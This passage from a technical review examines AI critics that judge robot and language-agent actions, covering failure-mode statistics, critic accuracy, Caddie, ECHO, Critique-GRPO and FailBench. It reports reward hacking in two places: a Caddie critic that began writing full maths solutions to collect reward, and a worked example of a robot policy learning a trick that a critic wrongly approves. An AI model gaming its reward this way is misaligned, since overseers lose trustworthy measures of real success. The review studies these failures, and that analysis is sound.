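|---|---|---|---|
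| Grasp | The robot didn't pick up the object, or lost it | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Interference | The robot hit or displaced something | 22.3% | 59.1% |
| Alignment | A held object or a contact missed its target | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Incomplete motion | The movement stopped short | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| Effect | The tool made contact but had no effect | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Choice | The action contradicted the stated intent | 0.2% | 18 of 21 |
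| Unresolved | The cause wasn't visible | under 0.1% | 2 of 4 |

GPT-6 Astra fixed most of its grasp failures without help from a critic. Outside feedback would probably help more with alignment failures, which are often small offsets of the kind RoboThink corrects. But even the finer labels for failed grasps, such as "closure beside the object", don't specify which side, so a robot could learn the direction only from the note. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) describes a critic that must give a correction as well as the failure type.

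The 0.2% share of choice failures shows that GPT-6 Astra does what it says it will do. It doesn't support Du and colleagues' stronger claim that the model reliably understands what it is supposed to do. Under their definition, if the task is to press key 3 but the model writes "press key 7" and presses 7, the action counts as achieved.

For the same reason, action-level success is a poor substitute for task success. On RoboDojo, the largest benchmark, the critic marked 77% of actions as achieved, but only 22% of episodes succeeded. On LIBERO-MAX, it marked 50% as achieved, but 98% of episodes succeeded. If engineers used these verdicts as a reward, the policy could raise its score by outputting easier intents.

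Requiring written intents doesn't seem to make the robot less successful. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42 of 76 task instances both with and without the requirement.

### The test on 400 actions

To check the critic, people labelled 400 actions using the same information. They judged 136 as achieved and 264 as failed. In the table below, "both" is the share of all 400 actions for which a critic got the outcome right and, for a failure, the failure mode too:

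| Critic | Outcome | Failure mode | Both | Cost for 400 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.25% | 80.68% | 71.25% | $26.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the intent | 25.25% | 25.00% | 24.50% | $25.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.25% | 72.73% | 71.00% | $26.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.50% | 62.12% | 69.75% | $5.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 54.50% | 32.20% | 52.50% | $9.06 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, before fine-tuning | 52.50% | 32.58% | 34.75% | $1.34 |
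| Muse-Glimmer-30B, fine-tuned | 76.25% | 74.24% | 67.75% | $0.79 |

A critic that always answered "failed" would get 66% on outcome, so GPT-6 Astra's 79.25% is only about 13 points better than that. Cohen's kappa allows for this, since it is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. GPT-6 Astra's kappa was 0.497 for outcome and 0.600 for failure mode. Claude Fable 5.2 had a slightly higher kappa for outcome, 0.523, despite its lower accuracy.

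Without the intent, the critic scored 25.25%, far worse than if it had always answered "failed", because it marked most actions as unverifiable. The published prompt instructs it to do this when the intent is missing. If the researchers kept this instruction for the test, the result mostly shows that the critic followed it. A better test would let the critic guess the intent from the motion. The cup example suggests that it would often guess wrong, but probably not three times out of four.

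Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in how many faults they name correctly mostly because they miss different numbers of failures. This suggests a different picture from Du and colleagues' conclusion that current models can judge whether an action succeeded and that naming the physical cause is the harder problem. A critic names a failure mode only after answering "failed", so the published percentages can be used to calculate how many of the 264 failures each critic detected. Kimi K3.1 Pro detected 93 and named the right mode for 85 of them, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 183 and named 164 correctly, and GPT-6 Astra detected 245 and named 213 correctly. All three named the fault correctly in about nine out of ten of the failures they detected, though those may have been the easier ones, and "grasp" is often a good guess.

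Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, is an exception. Before fine-tuning, it detected 157 failures and named the right mode for only 86. After Du and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12,844 actions labelled by GPT-6 Astra, it detected 230 and named the right mode for 196.

Fine-tuning also makes the method affordable at scale. GPT-6 Astra costs about 6.5 cents per action, and an average RoboDojo episode has 50 actions, so judging one episode costs over $3. D&A scores a whole attempt at once for a few cents. The fine-tuned model costs about 0.2 cents per action, or 10 cents per episode, excluding its training labels, which would cost roughly $840 at GPT-6 Astra's rate.

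### How far to trust the labels

The paper calls GPT-6 Astra a reliable critic because its agreement with people exceeds 90% on both outcome and failure mode. That figure comes from a second round, in which the annotators rechecked every action where GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with them. They accepted its answer in most cases, and the researchers counted those answers as correct.

This procedure could only raise the agreement. Nobody rechecked the actions on which the critic and the annotators agreed, so any mistakes they shared stayed in. The other critics didn't get a second round, so their scores aren't comparable with the 90%. Du and colleagues explain that many disagreements involved two faults in one action, such as a shallow grasp that also tipped the object over. That is a good reason to accept a different failure mode, but it doesn't explain the 83 actions where the critic and the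 annotators disagreed about the outcome. The paper also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed with each other, so we don't know what score a careful person would get.

There is a further problem, because GPT-6 Astra both performed the actions in the analysed episodes and judged them. Language models often favour their own outputs, so it might have gone easy on itself. Du and colleagues checked for this by counting how many of the 264 failures each critic had passed as achieved. GPT-6 Astra passed 19, the fewest of the critics they compared. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 81, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 75. (The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 can't be right if its failure-mode accuracy is, since 75 missed failures would leave 189, and it supposedly named the correct mode for 192.)

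The low count partly reflects how the researchers chose the actions. The 400 come from a dataset with three failed actions for every achieved one, according to GPT-6 Astra's own labels. A sample with so few actions that GPT-6 Astra had passed can't contain many that it passed wrongly. The full breakdown, which follows from the published percentages, is more informative:

| | GPT-6 Astra: achieved | GPT-6 Astra: failed |
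|---|---|---|
| People: achieved | 72 | 64 |
| People: failed | 19 | 245 |

The critic rejected 64 of the 136 actions that people considered successful, but the sampling exaggerates this strictness too. The table is safer to read by column. People's labels matched 79% of GPT-6 Astra's "failed" verdicts and 79% of its "achieved" verdicts.

That second figure matters for the wider analysis, where achieved actions are much more common. GPT-6 Astra marked about 81,000 RoboDojo actions as achieved and 10,000 as failed. If people would have judged a fifth of those achieved actions to be failures, the critic missed around 17,000 failures, more than it found. The re-inspection probably lowers this estimate, but the paper doesn't give corrected counts. The reported shares of each failure mode therefore cover only the failures GPT-6 Astra detected, and may differ from the shares among all the failures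 it made.

The fine-tuned model inherits these uncertainties because it learned from GPT-6 Astra's labels. It approved 75 of the 136 actions that people considered successful, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72. It was tested on episodes outside its training data, but only from the same benchmarks and policies. It also needs a stated intent, which most VLAs can't provide.

### When one failure has two causes

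AgentRoboCritic allows one failure mode per action, even though the re-inspection found actions with two faults. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two arms opening a locked door. One arm has to hold a key turned while the other pushes hard enough, and the force required is hidden. In 386 attempts, the door stayed shut because the arms acted at different times (133), the push was too weak (134) or both (119). A single failure mode would leave out one of the faults in each of those 119 attempts.

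The researchers replayed each failure with different corrections. Changing the timing alone fixed only 3 of the 119 failures with two causes, and pushing harder alone fixed none. Changing both timing and force fixed 81. A diagnoser that named a single cause therefore led to repairs for 211 of 386 failures within two tries.

A simpler strategy led to 297 repairs, as many as a system that knew the true cause. It checked only whether the two arms had acted at the same time, made the matching correction and, if that failed, made both corrections. Knowing the true cause helped mainly on the first try, with 289 repairs compared with 200 for the simpler strategy. If a robot can safely try again, allowing for a second cause can therefore be as useful as an exact diagnosis.

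Bonin and colleagues also found that a VLM's diagnosis can depend on how the question is worded. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B two images from each attempt and asked, in three wordings, whether the hand with the key had been late. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the answers scored between 0.47 and 0.98. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state scored 0.98 or higher, so the internal state contained the information even when the answer didn't reflect it. AgentRoboCritic's published results come from one prompt, and some of the gaps between its critics might be smaller or larger with another.

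### One retry with the critique

Du and colleagues returned the critique to the robot in only one test. In a simulated task, GPT-6 Astra had to water a plant with a spray bottle, and its first attempt ran out of time. The researchers then started two new attempts from the same position. In both, they told the model that the earlier attempt had failed and showed it three of its intents from that attempt. In one, they also gave it the critic's remarks on those three actions, including that the nozzle still faced away from the plant after the hand had turned.

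The attempt with the remarks succeeded. The one without them failed when the robot pulled the trigger while the bottle was pointing away from the plant, which is the mistake the first remark described. This match makes it plausible that the critique helped. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't act the same way each time, and it succeeded in 64% of the 11 episodes from this benchmark. If every attempt had a 64% chance of success regardless of feedback, this pair of outcomes would occur 23% of the time.

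The successful attempt also used 164 calls to the simulator and the failed one only 12, so the remarks may have helped by making the model more cautious. Repeating both conditions many times, and adding a third with remarks about a different failure, would show whether the content of the remarks made the difference.

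## Written feedback for language agents: Caddie, co-evolving critics and Critique-GRPO

AgentRoboCritic's plant-watering robot got one retry with a critique and one without. Language agents can easily repeat a task thousands of times, so researchers have measured the effect of written feedback on them far more thoroughly. These agents are language models, which can read advice before any special training. In most of the tests, they answer questions, shop online, serve customers, write essays or solve maths problems. Only two of the environments below simulate physical tasks, both in text. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by choosing written commands from a list, and in SciWorld it carries out science experiments.

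### Rewarding a critic for advice that helps

EQA-RM and AgentRoboCritic's fine-tuned model learned from labels giving the correct judgement. Caddie, a training method from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, October 2026), instead rewards a critic if the agent succeeds after reading the critic's advice. It uses no labels of correct judgements.

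The agent, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, stays frozen throughout. It starts a task and stops at a random step. The critic, which begins as a copy of the same model, reads everything so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and some advice. The agent then continues from the same point once for each critique. In general, with N continuations per critique, critique i earns

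R_i = (1/N) Σ R(τ_(i,n)),

where τ_(i,n) is the n-th attempt completed with that critique, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Caddie turns these rewards into advantages in the same way as GRPO. If 4 of the 16 critiques lead to success, those four get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. When all 16 have the same outcome, the group teaches the critic nothing and the algorithm discards it.

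The main experiments run only one continuation per critique (N = 1), so a good critique can score 0 because the agent was unlucky. Running five continuations per critique gave similar results but took more compute.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for ALFWorld and for two versions of MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In one version the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. The success rates were:

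| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, prompted only | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the critic's training, which added almost 30 percentage points on ALFWorld. Before training, the critic's advice made the agent slightly less successful. Advice from Kimi K3, a far larger model, was also much less useful than the trained critic's, except on the Wikipedia questions, where the two were close.

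The advice also helped agents that were not involved in the training. With the supplied passages, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 38.6% to 51.0%. When a second copy of Kimi K3 was the critic, the success rate fell to 30.2%.

### When to ask

Polezhaev and colleagues tried three ways of deciding when to call the critic: at a random step within a fixed window, with a fixed probability at every step, or when the agent requests advice through a tool. They used the window in training and the tool in the main tests, with at most three requests per attempt.

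The timing of a critique made a large difference. In a test on the supplied passages, with one critique per attempt, the agent succeeded 17.8% of the time when the critique came at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. Some effects of timing were harder to explain than others. In one simple case, an airline customer-service task, a critique at step 2 could stop the agent from following the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had often committed to it.

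Letting the agent decide when to ask for advice avoids choosing a step in advance, but agents don't always ask at the best moment. In one selected comparison on Wikipedia questions, a larger agent succeeded 25.9% of the time with advice at step 4 and 19.1% when it could choose when to ask.

### When the critic does the task itself

A critic rewarded for the agent's success can get that reward without teaching the agent anything. On maths problems, Caddie's critic began writing out full solutions after a few hundred training steps, because it got the highest possible reward when the agent copied a correct one. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore intend the method for tasks where the agent still has to gather information by acting.

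The MuSiQue critics were also tested on web research and customer service without further training. The Wikipedia critic raised average success in all six combinations of agent and task, by 1 to 8 points. The critic is instructed not to complete the task, but some of the published advice contains the exact function to call and the values to enter, or the final answer to return. In those cases the agent benefits from a second model's decision, so the result is weak evidence of the value of explaining an error.

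The experiments also do not show that text is better than a score. A numeric critic could have ranked several possible next steps for the agent, and Polezhaev and colleagues say a fair comparison would have to give both critics the same computing budget.

### Why advice goes stale

A critic learns to fix the mistakes its agent makes during training. If the agent then improves, the critic may keep warning it about mistakes it no longer makes.

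One of Caddie's experiments shows that a critic can be out of date for one task and still useful for another. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent itself on MuSiQue with a numeric reward until it stopped improving, at 49.7% with the supplied passages. The critic trained with the original agent raised this by only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it by 13.9. On Wikipedia questions, however, the old critic helped slightly more than the new one, which had trained only with supplied passages.

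Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the critic and the agent together. Their method, ECHO, repeats a cycle:

1. The agent attempts a task and receives an official score, s_o.
2. The critic reads the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again eight times, with a different critique each time, and each retry gets a score, s_r.
4. GRPO updates the agent using the retry scores and the critic using the improvement.

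The critic's reward is

r = ln((1 − s_o + η) / (1 − s_r + η)),

with η set to 0.1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The aim is to make the critic look for the small remaining flaws in good attempts.

In practice, the formula has less effect than one would expect from these numbers. All eight critiques in a group concern the same first attempt, so s_o cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. The formula still gives differences between retries more weight near a perfect score. On ALFWorld, where every score is 0 or 1, it changes nothing. On the two tasks with partial scores, replacing it with the plain difference s_r − s_o lowered results by about 3 and 4 points.

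In this cycle, the critic's prompt contains the official score, the scoring rules and an instruction to treat the score as correct. The critic therefore explains a known result and never has to work out whether an attempt failed. Several critics in the AgentRoboCritic test lost most of their accuracy at that step.

Li and colleagues compared ECHO with GRPO alone and with a version in which the critic stayed frozen. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B out of 100:

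| Training | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch (research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On the two physical tasks, numeric rewards alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and ECHO added less than 4 points. LaGEA's results had the same pattern. ECHO added much more on DeepSearch, where numeric rewards alone had achieved little.

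The agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic on both physical tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent followed outdated advice too closely. But they appear to have frozen the critic from the start. If so, it was also untrained, and the comparison can't separate the two problems. Freezing a critic halfway through joint training would be a better test. A larger agent, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with a frozen critic than with none on every task except SciWorld.

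The critiques became more specific during training. Early on, more than 60% gave only general guidance. By the late phase, that share had dropped to about 10%, and over 40% of critiques pointed to a precise error. Joint training took 11% to 25% longer than GRPO alone, mostly because the agent had more text to process during its retries.

### Three ways to reward a critique

If an agent improves after reading a critique, the critique may not be the reason, because a second attempt is often better anyway. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks that have no single correct answer. They trained three critics with different rewards, using a language model as the judge each time:

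- **Critique quality.** The judge reads the first answer and the critique, and rates whether the critique is valid, specific and practical. The critic can score well with advice that the writer is unable to carry out.
- **Improvement.** The judge compares the first answer with the revision and doesn't consider the critique. An irrelevant critique earns a reward if the writer happens to improve.
- **Both together.** The judge reads the first answer, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that particular aspect improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues call this TAIScore.

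They then had the same model, Qwen3-8B, revise the same first answers with feedback from each critic. The answers started at 72.3 on WritingBench, a writing test:

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, just a second draft | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's comments on a different answer | 0.55 |
| Much larger critic, prompted only | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 1.90 |
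| Critic rewarded for improvement | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

The third row is the control missing from the LaGEA and D&A experiments. Well-written advice about the wrong answer was worse than no advice, so the writer was using the content of the advice. A second draft alone would have produced around a third of the best critic's gain.

TAIScore's advantage over the other rewards is smaller and less certain. When Kim and colleagues trained the writer on its own improved answers, it reached 75.2 with the critique-quality reward, 75.6 with the improvement reward and 76.0 with TAIScore. Updating the writer and critic in turn raised the TAIScore result to 76.7. People preferred the TAIScore version to one trained with the larger critic on 35 of 50 prompts, but they didn't compare the three rewards. The improvement reward came from comparing two answers, so it may have given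 the critic less detail to learn from than a ten-point scale would have.

A critique's usefulness also depends on the model that receives it. In an earlier test, Kim and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones, and the critiques looked better but the revisions hardly improved. Using a larger model to make the revisions helped much more, even with the same critiques. On web research, Caddie's smaller agent benefited most from suggestions about what to search for next, while its larger agent benefited most from advice to stop searching and answer.

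### Critique-GRPO: numbers alone against numbers with words

The studies above mainly compare one critic with another. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares numeric rewards alone with numeric rewards plus critiques. Its method, Critique-GRPO, first appeared in 2025 and trains language models on maths problems.

In Critique-GRPO, the model answers each problem several times. If all its answers are wrong, it rewrites each one using a critique. The algorithm adds a few of the rewrites to the original answers, choosing correct ones first, and gives every answer in the group a reward of 1 or 0. It then trains the model to produce the good rewrites from the problem alone, so that the model no longer needs the critique. It gives extra weight to correct steps that the model would rarely have written by itself.

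Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of critique. The shortest says only that the solution is incorrect, the next adds the right answer, and the longest goes through the solution step by step. They tested the trained models on eight sets of problems, five in maths and three in science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
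| Numeric rewards, GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Numeric rewards, improved GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique: "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique: "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique: step by step | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The paper's reported gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points compare Critique-GRPO with models that had no such training. Over the best numeric method in the table, the gains are 4.4 and 3.8 points, and these aren't entirely due to explanations. A version that gave only the word "incorrect", which carries the same information as a reward of 0, still gained 2.0 and 1.6 points, probably because the model got another try at hard problems and learned more from its rare successes. Step-by-step critiques added a further 2.5 and 2.2 points, but that version also used the critique's verdict to set the numeric reward, so the text wasn't the only change.

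A few questions account for much of the gain. AMC23 has 40 questions and AIME24 has 30, but each counts as much in the average as test sets with hundreds or thousands of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than four-fifths of the 4.4-point advantage over the best numeric method comes from nine additional correct answers on AMC23 and two on AIME24. The numeric method did slightly better on MATH-500 and one of the science sets.

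A test on hard training problems gives stronger evidence for explanations. After numeric training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of its training problems in all four attempts. When it could revise its answers, being told only that they were incorrect helped it solve 7% of these problems. Giving it the right answer as well did not raise that figure, but step-by-step critiques raised it to 55%. This fits the argument that a sparse reward gives a learner almost nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. However, the critiques came from another model and may have supplied some of the missing reasoning.

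### Turning a hint into targets for each token

Critique-GRPO has the model write a new answer. OpenClaw-RL instead measures how a hint from the user's reply changes the token probabilities in the old answer. Wang and colleagues turn these changes into training targets, so the language model acts as its own teacher. For a candidate token v, the advantage is

A_v = w_v · clip(log p_hint(v) − log p(v), −C, C),

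where p is the probability without the hint and p_hint the probability with it. The weight w_v is the token's share of the probability among the top candidates, normally four. The limit C, set to 1 for these agents, keeps any single token from having too much influence.

Suppose a user dislikes bold text. At the start of a sentence, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the symbol that begins bold text and 0.2 to the word "The". With the hint in the prompt, these become 0.1 and 0.5. If these are the only two candidates, rescaling their original probabilities to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The bold symbol's log-probability changes by −1.79, which the limit caps at −1, so its advantage is −0.75. The advantage of "The" is 0.25 × 0.92 = +0.23. Training then lowers the probability of the bold symbol and raises that of "The" without the hint in the prompt, so the model learns to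 avoid bold text without being told. The update also includes the ordinary reward for whether the user seemed satisfied.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the sessions before the model's first reply met a user's preference three times in a row:

| Training | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
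|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| No training, notes kept in memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when the model also learned from scores, but they were a poor replacement for scores. A bad hint can mislead the model, so the system generates several and chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. When Wang and colleagues instead chose hints at random in a test with a larger model, training took 16.1 sessions, slightly more than the 15.8 it took with scores alone.

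The last row of the table comes from Mem0, a program that stores notes about the user and shows them to the model later. It was as quick as training on both signals when each user had a separate model. The preferences were simple, such as wanting longer or friendlier comments. If a correction fits in a sentence and the learner can read, storing the sentence may be enough, although the model has to process it every time.

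### What doesn't carry over to a robot arm

When an ALFWorld agent chooses the command to take a cup, the simulator moves the cup, so the agent never has to position a gripper. Its mistakes are in planning, such as searching the wrong cupboard or forgetting to heat the food. Caddie's results are therefore relevant to robot planners like the one that used D&A's advice, but they are not evidence that a critic could correct a grasp that misses by two centimetres.

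Critique-GRPO and OpenClaw-RL also assume the learner does better once it has the text. An ordinary robot policy may do worse, as RoboThink's did before it learned to read corrections, and the outputs it produced with the text would then be poor training targets. RoboThink avoided this problem by using subtraction to calculate the corrected motion. OpenClaw-RL's formula also needs a probability for each possible output, so it is hard to use with policies like *π∗0.6* for the same reason PPO is.

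Caddie also requires that the agent be able to return to the same situation many times. This is easy in a text game, but with a real robot, a person would have to put a half-tipped cup back exactly as it was. Collecting enough attempts would also take a long time. Training the ALFWorld critic took 800 steps with batches of 128, or at least 100,000 continuations if each critique in a batch had one. SOLE-R1's real arm managed about 75 attempts an hour, and at that rate 100,000 would take about eight weeks without a break.

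These agents get their scores from a game, an answer key or a language model that can read the whole answer, and their critics read a complete written record. A robot's critic usually has to judge from camera images what happened and whether it worked. A simulator would be the natural place to try Caddie's method on a policy that already follows written corrections, because a simulator can restore a situation and report the true outcome.

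## How often robot critics are wrong, and what their errors do to training

A text game can report whether a language agent succeeded, but a robot's critic usually has to infer this from camera images. It can mistake a failure for a success (a false positive) or a success for a failure (a false negative). Two critics with the same number of errors can have very different effects on a robot that learns from them.

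### FailBench: thirteen models on recordings from fourteen sources

For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. The tasks range from putting food in a box to fitting parts into an assembly board. Nearly three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. People created most of the others by staging a mistake or altering a successful recording.

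Each model received the instruction and the images and had to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model classified correctly. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.5. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. FailBench didn't include GPT-6 Astra, the critic in AgentRoboCritic, and newer models may do better.

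The paper doesn't list false positives and false negatives separately, but its other figures allow an estimate. One model, RoboFAC-7B, labels almost every attempt a failure, so nearly all its errors are rejected successes. The paper reports how far each model's errors overlap with RoboFAC-7B's, which indicates how many of them are rejected successes too. The rest must be false positives. The last two columns below are estimates made this way and could be off by a few points:

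| Model | Balanced accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 36% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 40% | 22% |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 67% | 11% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 17% | 65% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | about 0% | 96% |

The top two models have almost the same balanced accuracy but opposite tendencies. Gemini accepts more than a third of failures, while Gemma rejects a third of successes. On 30 recordings from REFLECT, all of them failures, Gemini recognised 40% and Gemma 73%. (With different settings, Gemini recognised 57%.)

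Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. The estimates support this for Gemini, Qwen and Guardian but not for Gemma, even though the conclusion comes mainly from reading Gemma's reasoning. The researchers read a small share of Gemma's errors without a fixed protocol, and they don't claim statistical support for what they found. *FAER* (2026), a benchmark of 3,323 episodes of longer tasks such as cleaning a room, also found that nearly all of the 16 VLMs it tested overlooked many failures. It calls these errors false negatives because it counts a detected failure as the positive result.

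A critic with a high published accuracy may still be poor at telling successes from failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on their own test set, but 79.7% of the attempts in that set were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as high. On FailBench's sample of the same data, RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes.

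None of the five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures beat the general-purpose model it started from, although two of the differences were negligible. Guardian did much better than its base model on altered recordings of the kind its developers had used, scoring 0.85 against 0.56. When the two sources that matched its developers' data are excluded, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

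Accuracy depended mostly on what the critic had to see. Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of real tabletop tasks, but no model exceeded 0.60 on the assembly recordings, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, a detail that may be only a few dozen pixels wide. A majority vote of the three best models barely helped, scoring 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly. Sometimes the camera doesn't show the decisive detail at all, and none of the 27 evaluators Liang and colleagues tested in their survey signalled when this happened.

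### Telling two similar frames apart

A critic that chooses a robot's next motion has to notice even smaller differences, since a gripper one millimetre out of place can miss. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, researchers at Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute measured this with pairs of camera frames from eight simulated kitchen tasks. The critic had to pick the frame that showed more progress, and guessing would give 50%:

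| Critic | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GVL | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 54.7% |
| ProgressLM, fine-tuned on the same tasks | 61.0% |
| ROVER, which splits a video into subtasks | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on successes only | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on successes and failures | 93.6% |

To build the training pairs, the researchers ran a policy from the same starting position several times until they had both successes and failures. Some pairs contain two frames from one successful attempt, 4 to 16 steps apart, with the later frame labelled as further along. Others contain a frame from a success and the frame at the same step of a failure, with the success labelled as better. Because both attempts began in the same position, the critic can't easily rely on irrelevant differences in where the objects were. The method needs only one label per attempt, but some of the pair labels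 must be arbitrary, because the two frames are nearly identical at the first step and an attempt that later fails may be ahead for a while.

Leaving out the failures lowered overall accuracy by only 5 points, but accuracy on pairs with one success and one failure fell by 26%. That loss mattered when the critic guided a robot. At each decision, the policy proposed 100 motions, and the system kept five that differed widely. A video model predicted how each would end, the critic compared all ten pairs of predictions, and the robot carried out the motion whose prediction won the most comparisons.

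On three real-arm tasks, successes rose from 40 to 56 out of 150 trials, a reported gain of 11 percentage points. With the critic trained only on successes, the robot did no better than the policy alone on one of the two tasks tested and succeeded in just one more trial on the other. In simulation, average success rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. It rose on 12 of 18 tasks but fell on five, including a drop from 88.8% to 75.7% on the task of moving an object from a sink to a counter. The critic was given each motion's actual outcome from the simulator, so bad video predictions can't explain those losses. The critic may have chosen wrongly, or the system may have given it too many unusual motions to choose from.

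This critic only picks the better of two frames, without explaining why. It can therefore help the robot avoid a bad motion but can't suggest an alternative that the policy didn't propose.

### Why most approvals can be wrong

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and that a critic is right about 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, its verdicts would be:

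| | Critic: success | Critic: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Real failures (900) | 180 | 720 |

The critic approves 260 attempts, but only 80 of them, or 31%, are real successes. In general, the share of approvals that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the policy's success rate, s is the share of successes that the critic accepts and f is the share of failures that it accepts. With p at 10%, the estimates for FailBench give 21% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Gemma. Gemma would be the safer critic for this policy, despite its slightly lower balanced accuracy. For 90% of approvals to be real, a critic that accepts 80% of successes could accept only about 1% of failures.

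The problem shrinks as the policy improves. When half of all attempts succeed, 80% of the original critic's approvals are correct. An engineer can also change which attempts the critic judges. VLMeg, the system in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), uses a VLM to judge an attempt only if the robot's behaviour resembled an expert's. This removes obvious failures, so successes make up a larger share of the attempts that remain. But the remaining failures are harder to detect, because the robot moved almost as it would in a successful attempt and the object ended up in a slightly different state. The VLM's accuracy on these failures may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

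### What the robot learns from the errors

In a simple training method, the policy imitates every approved attempt and then tries again. If it reproduces successes and failures in the same proportions as the approved set, and the critic's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of success by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The policy therefore improves even though 69% of the first approved set consists of failures.

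Errors are usually not random, however. Suppose that all 180 false positives are the same trick, in which the gripper closes between the camera and the cup. The critic always approves this trick and rejects every other kind of failure. Its accuracy at the start is the same as before, but the policy learns something different:

| Round of training | Real success, random errors | Real success, repeated trick | Attempts approved, repeated trick |
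|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 94% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 22% | 96% |

After the first round, the policy gets worse while the critic approves more of its attempts. The trick spreads because the critic approves it every time but approves a real grasp only 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning would also reinforce the trick more strongly. With a reward of 1 for approval, the average reward at the start is 0.26, so the advantage is +0.74 for the trick and averages +0.54 for a real grasp.

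Real cases are rarely this extreme. Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening policy, for example, succeeded more often after training on a learned reward but also opened the wrong drawer more often. The calculation shows that a critic's accuracy on a fixed test set can't predict the result, because training shifts the robot's failures towards the kinds that the critic misses.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

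Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the effects of missing and false rewards separately in computer games. They started with a reward model that rewarded the agent for reaching each correct subgoal. In one version, they removed some of these rewards. In the other, they kept them all but added a small one-time reward at some of the other locations on the map. The agents' final scores fell more with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

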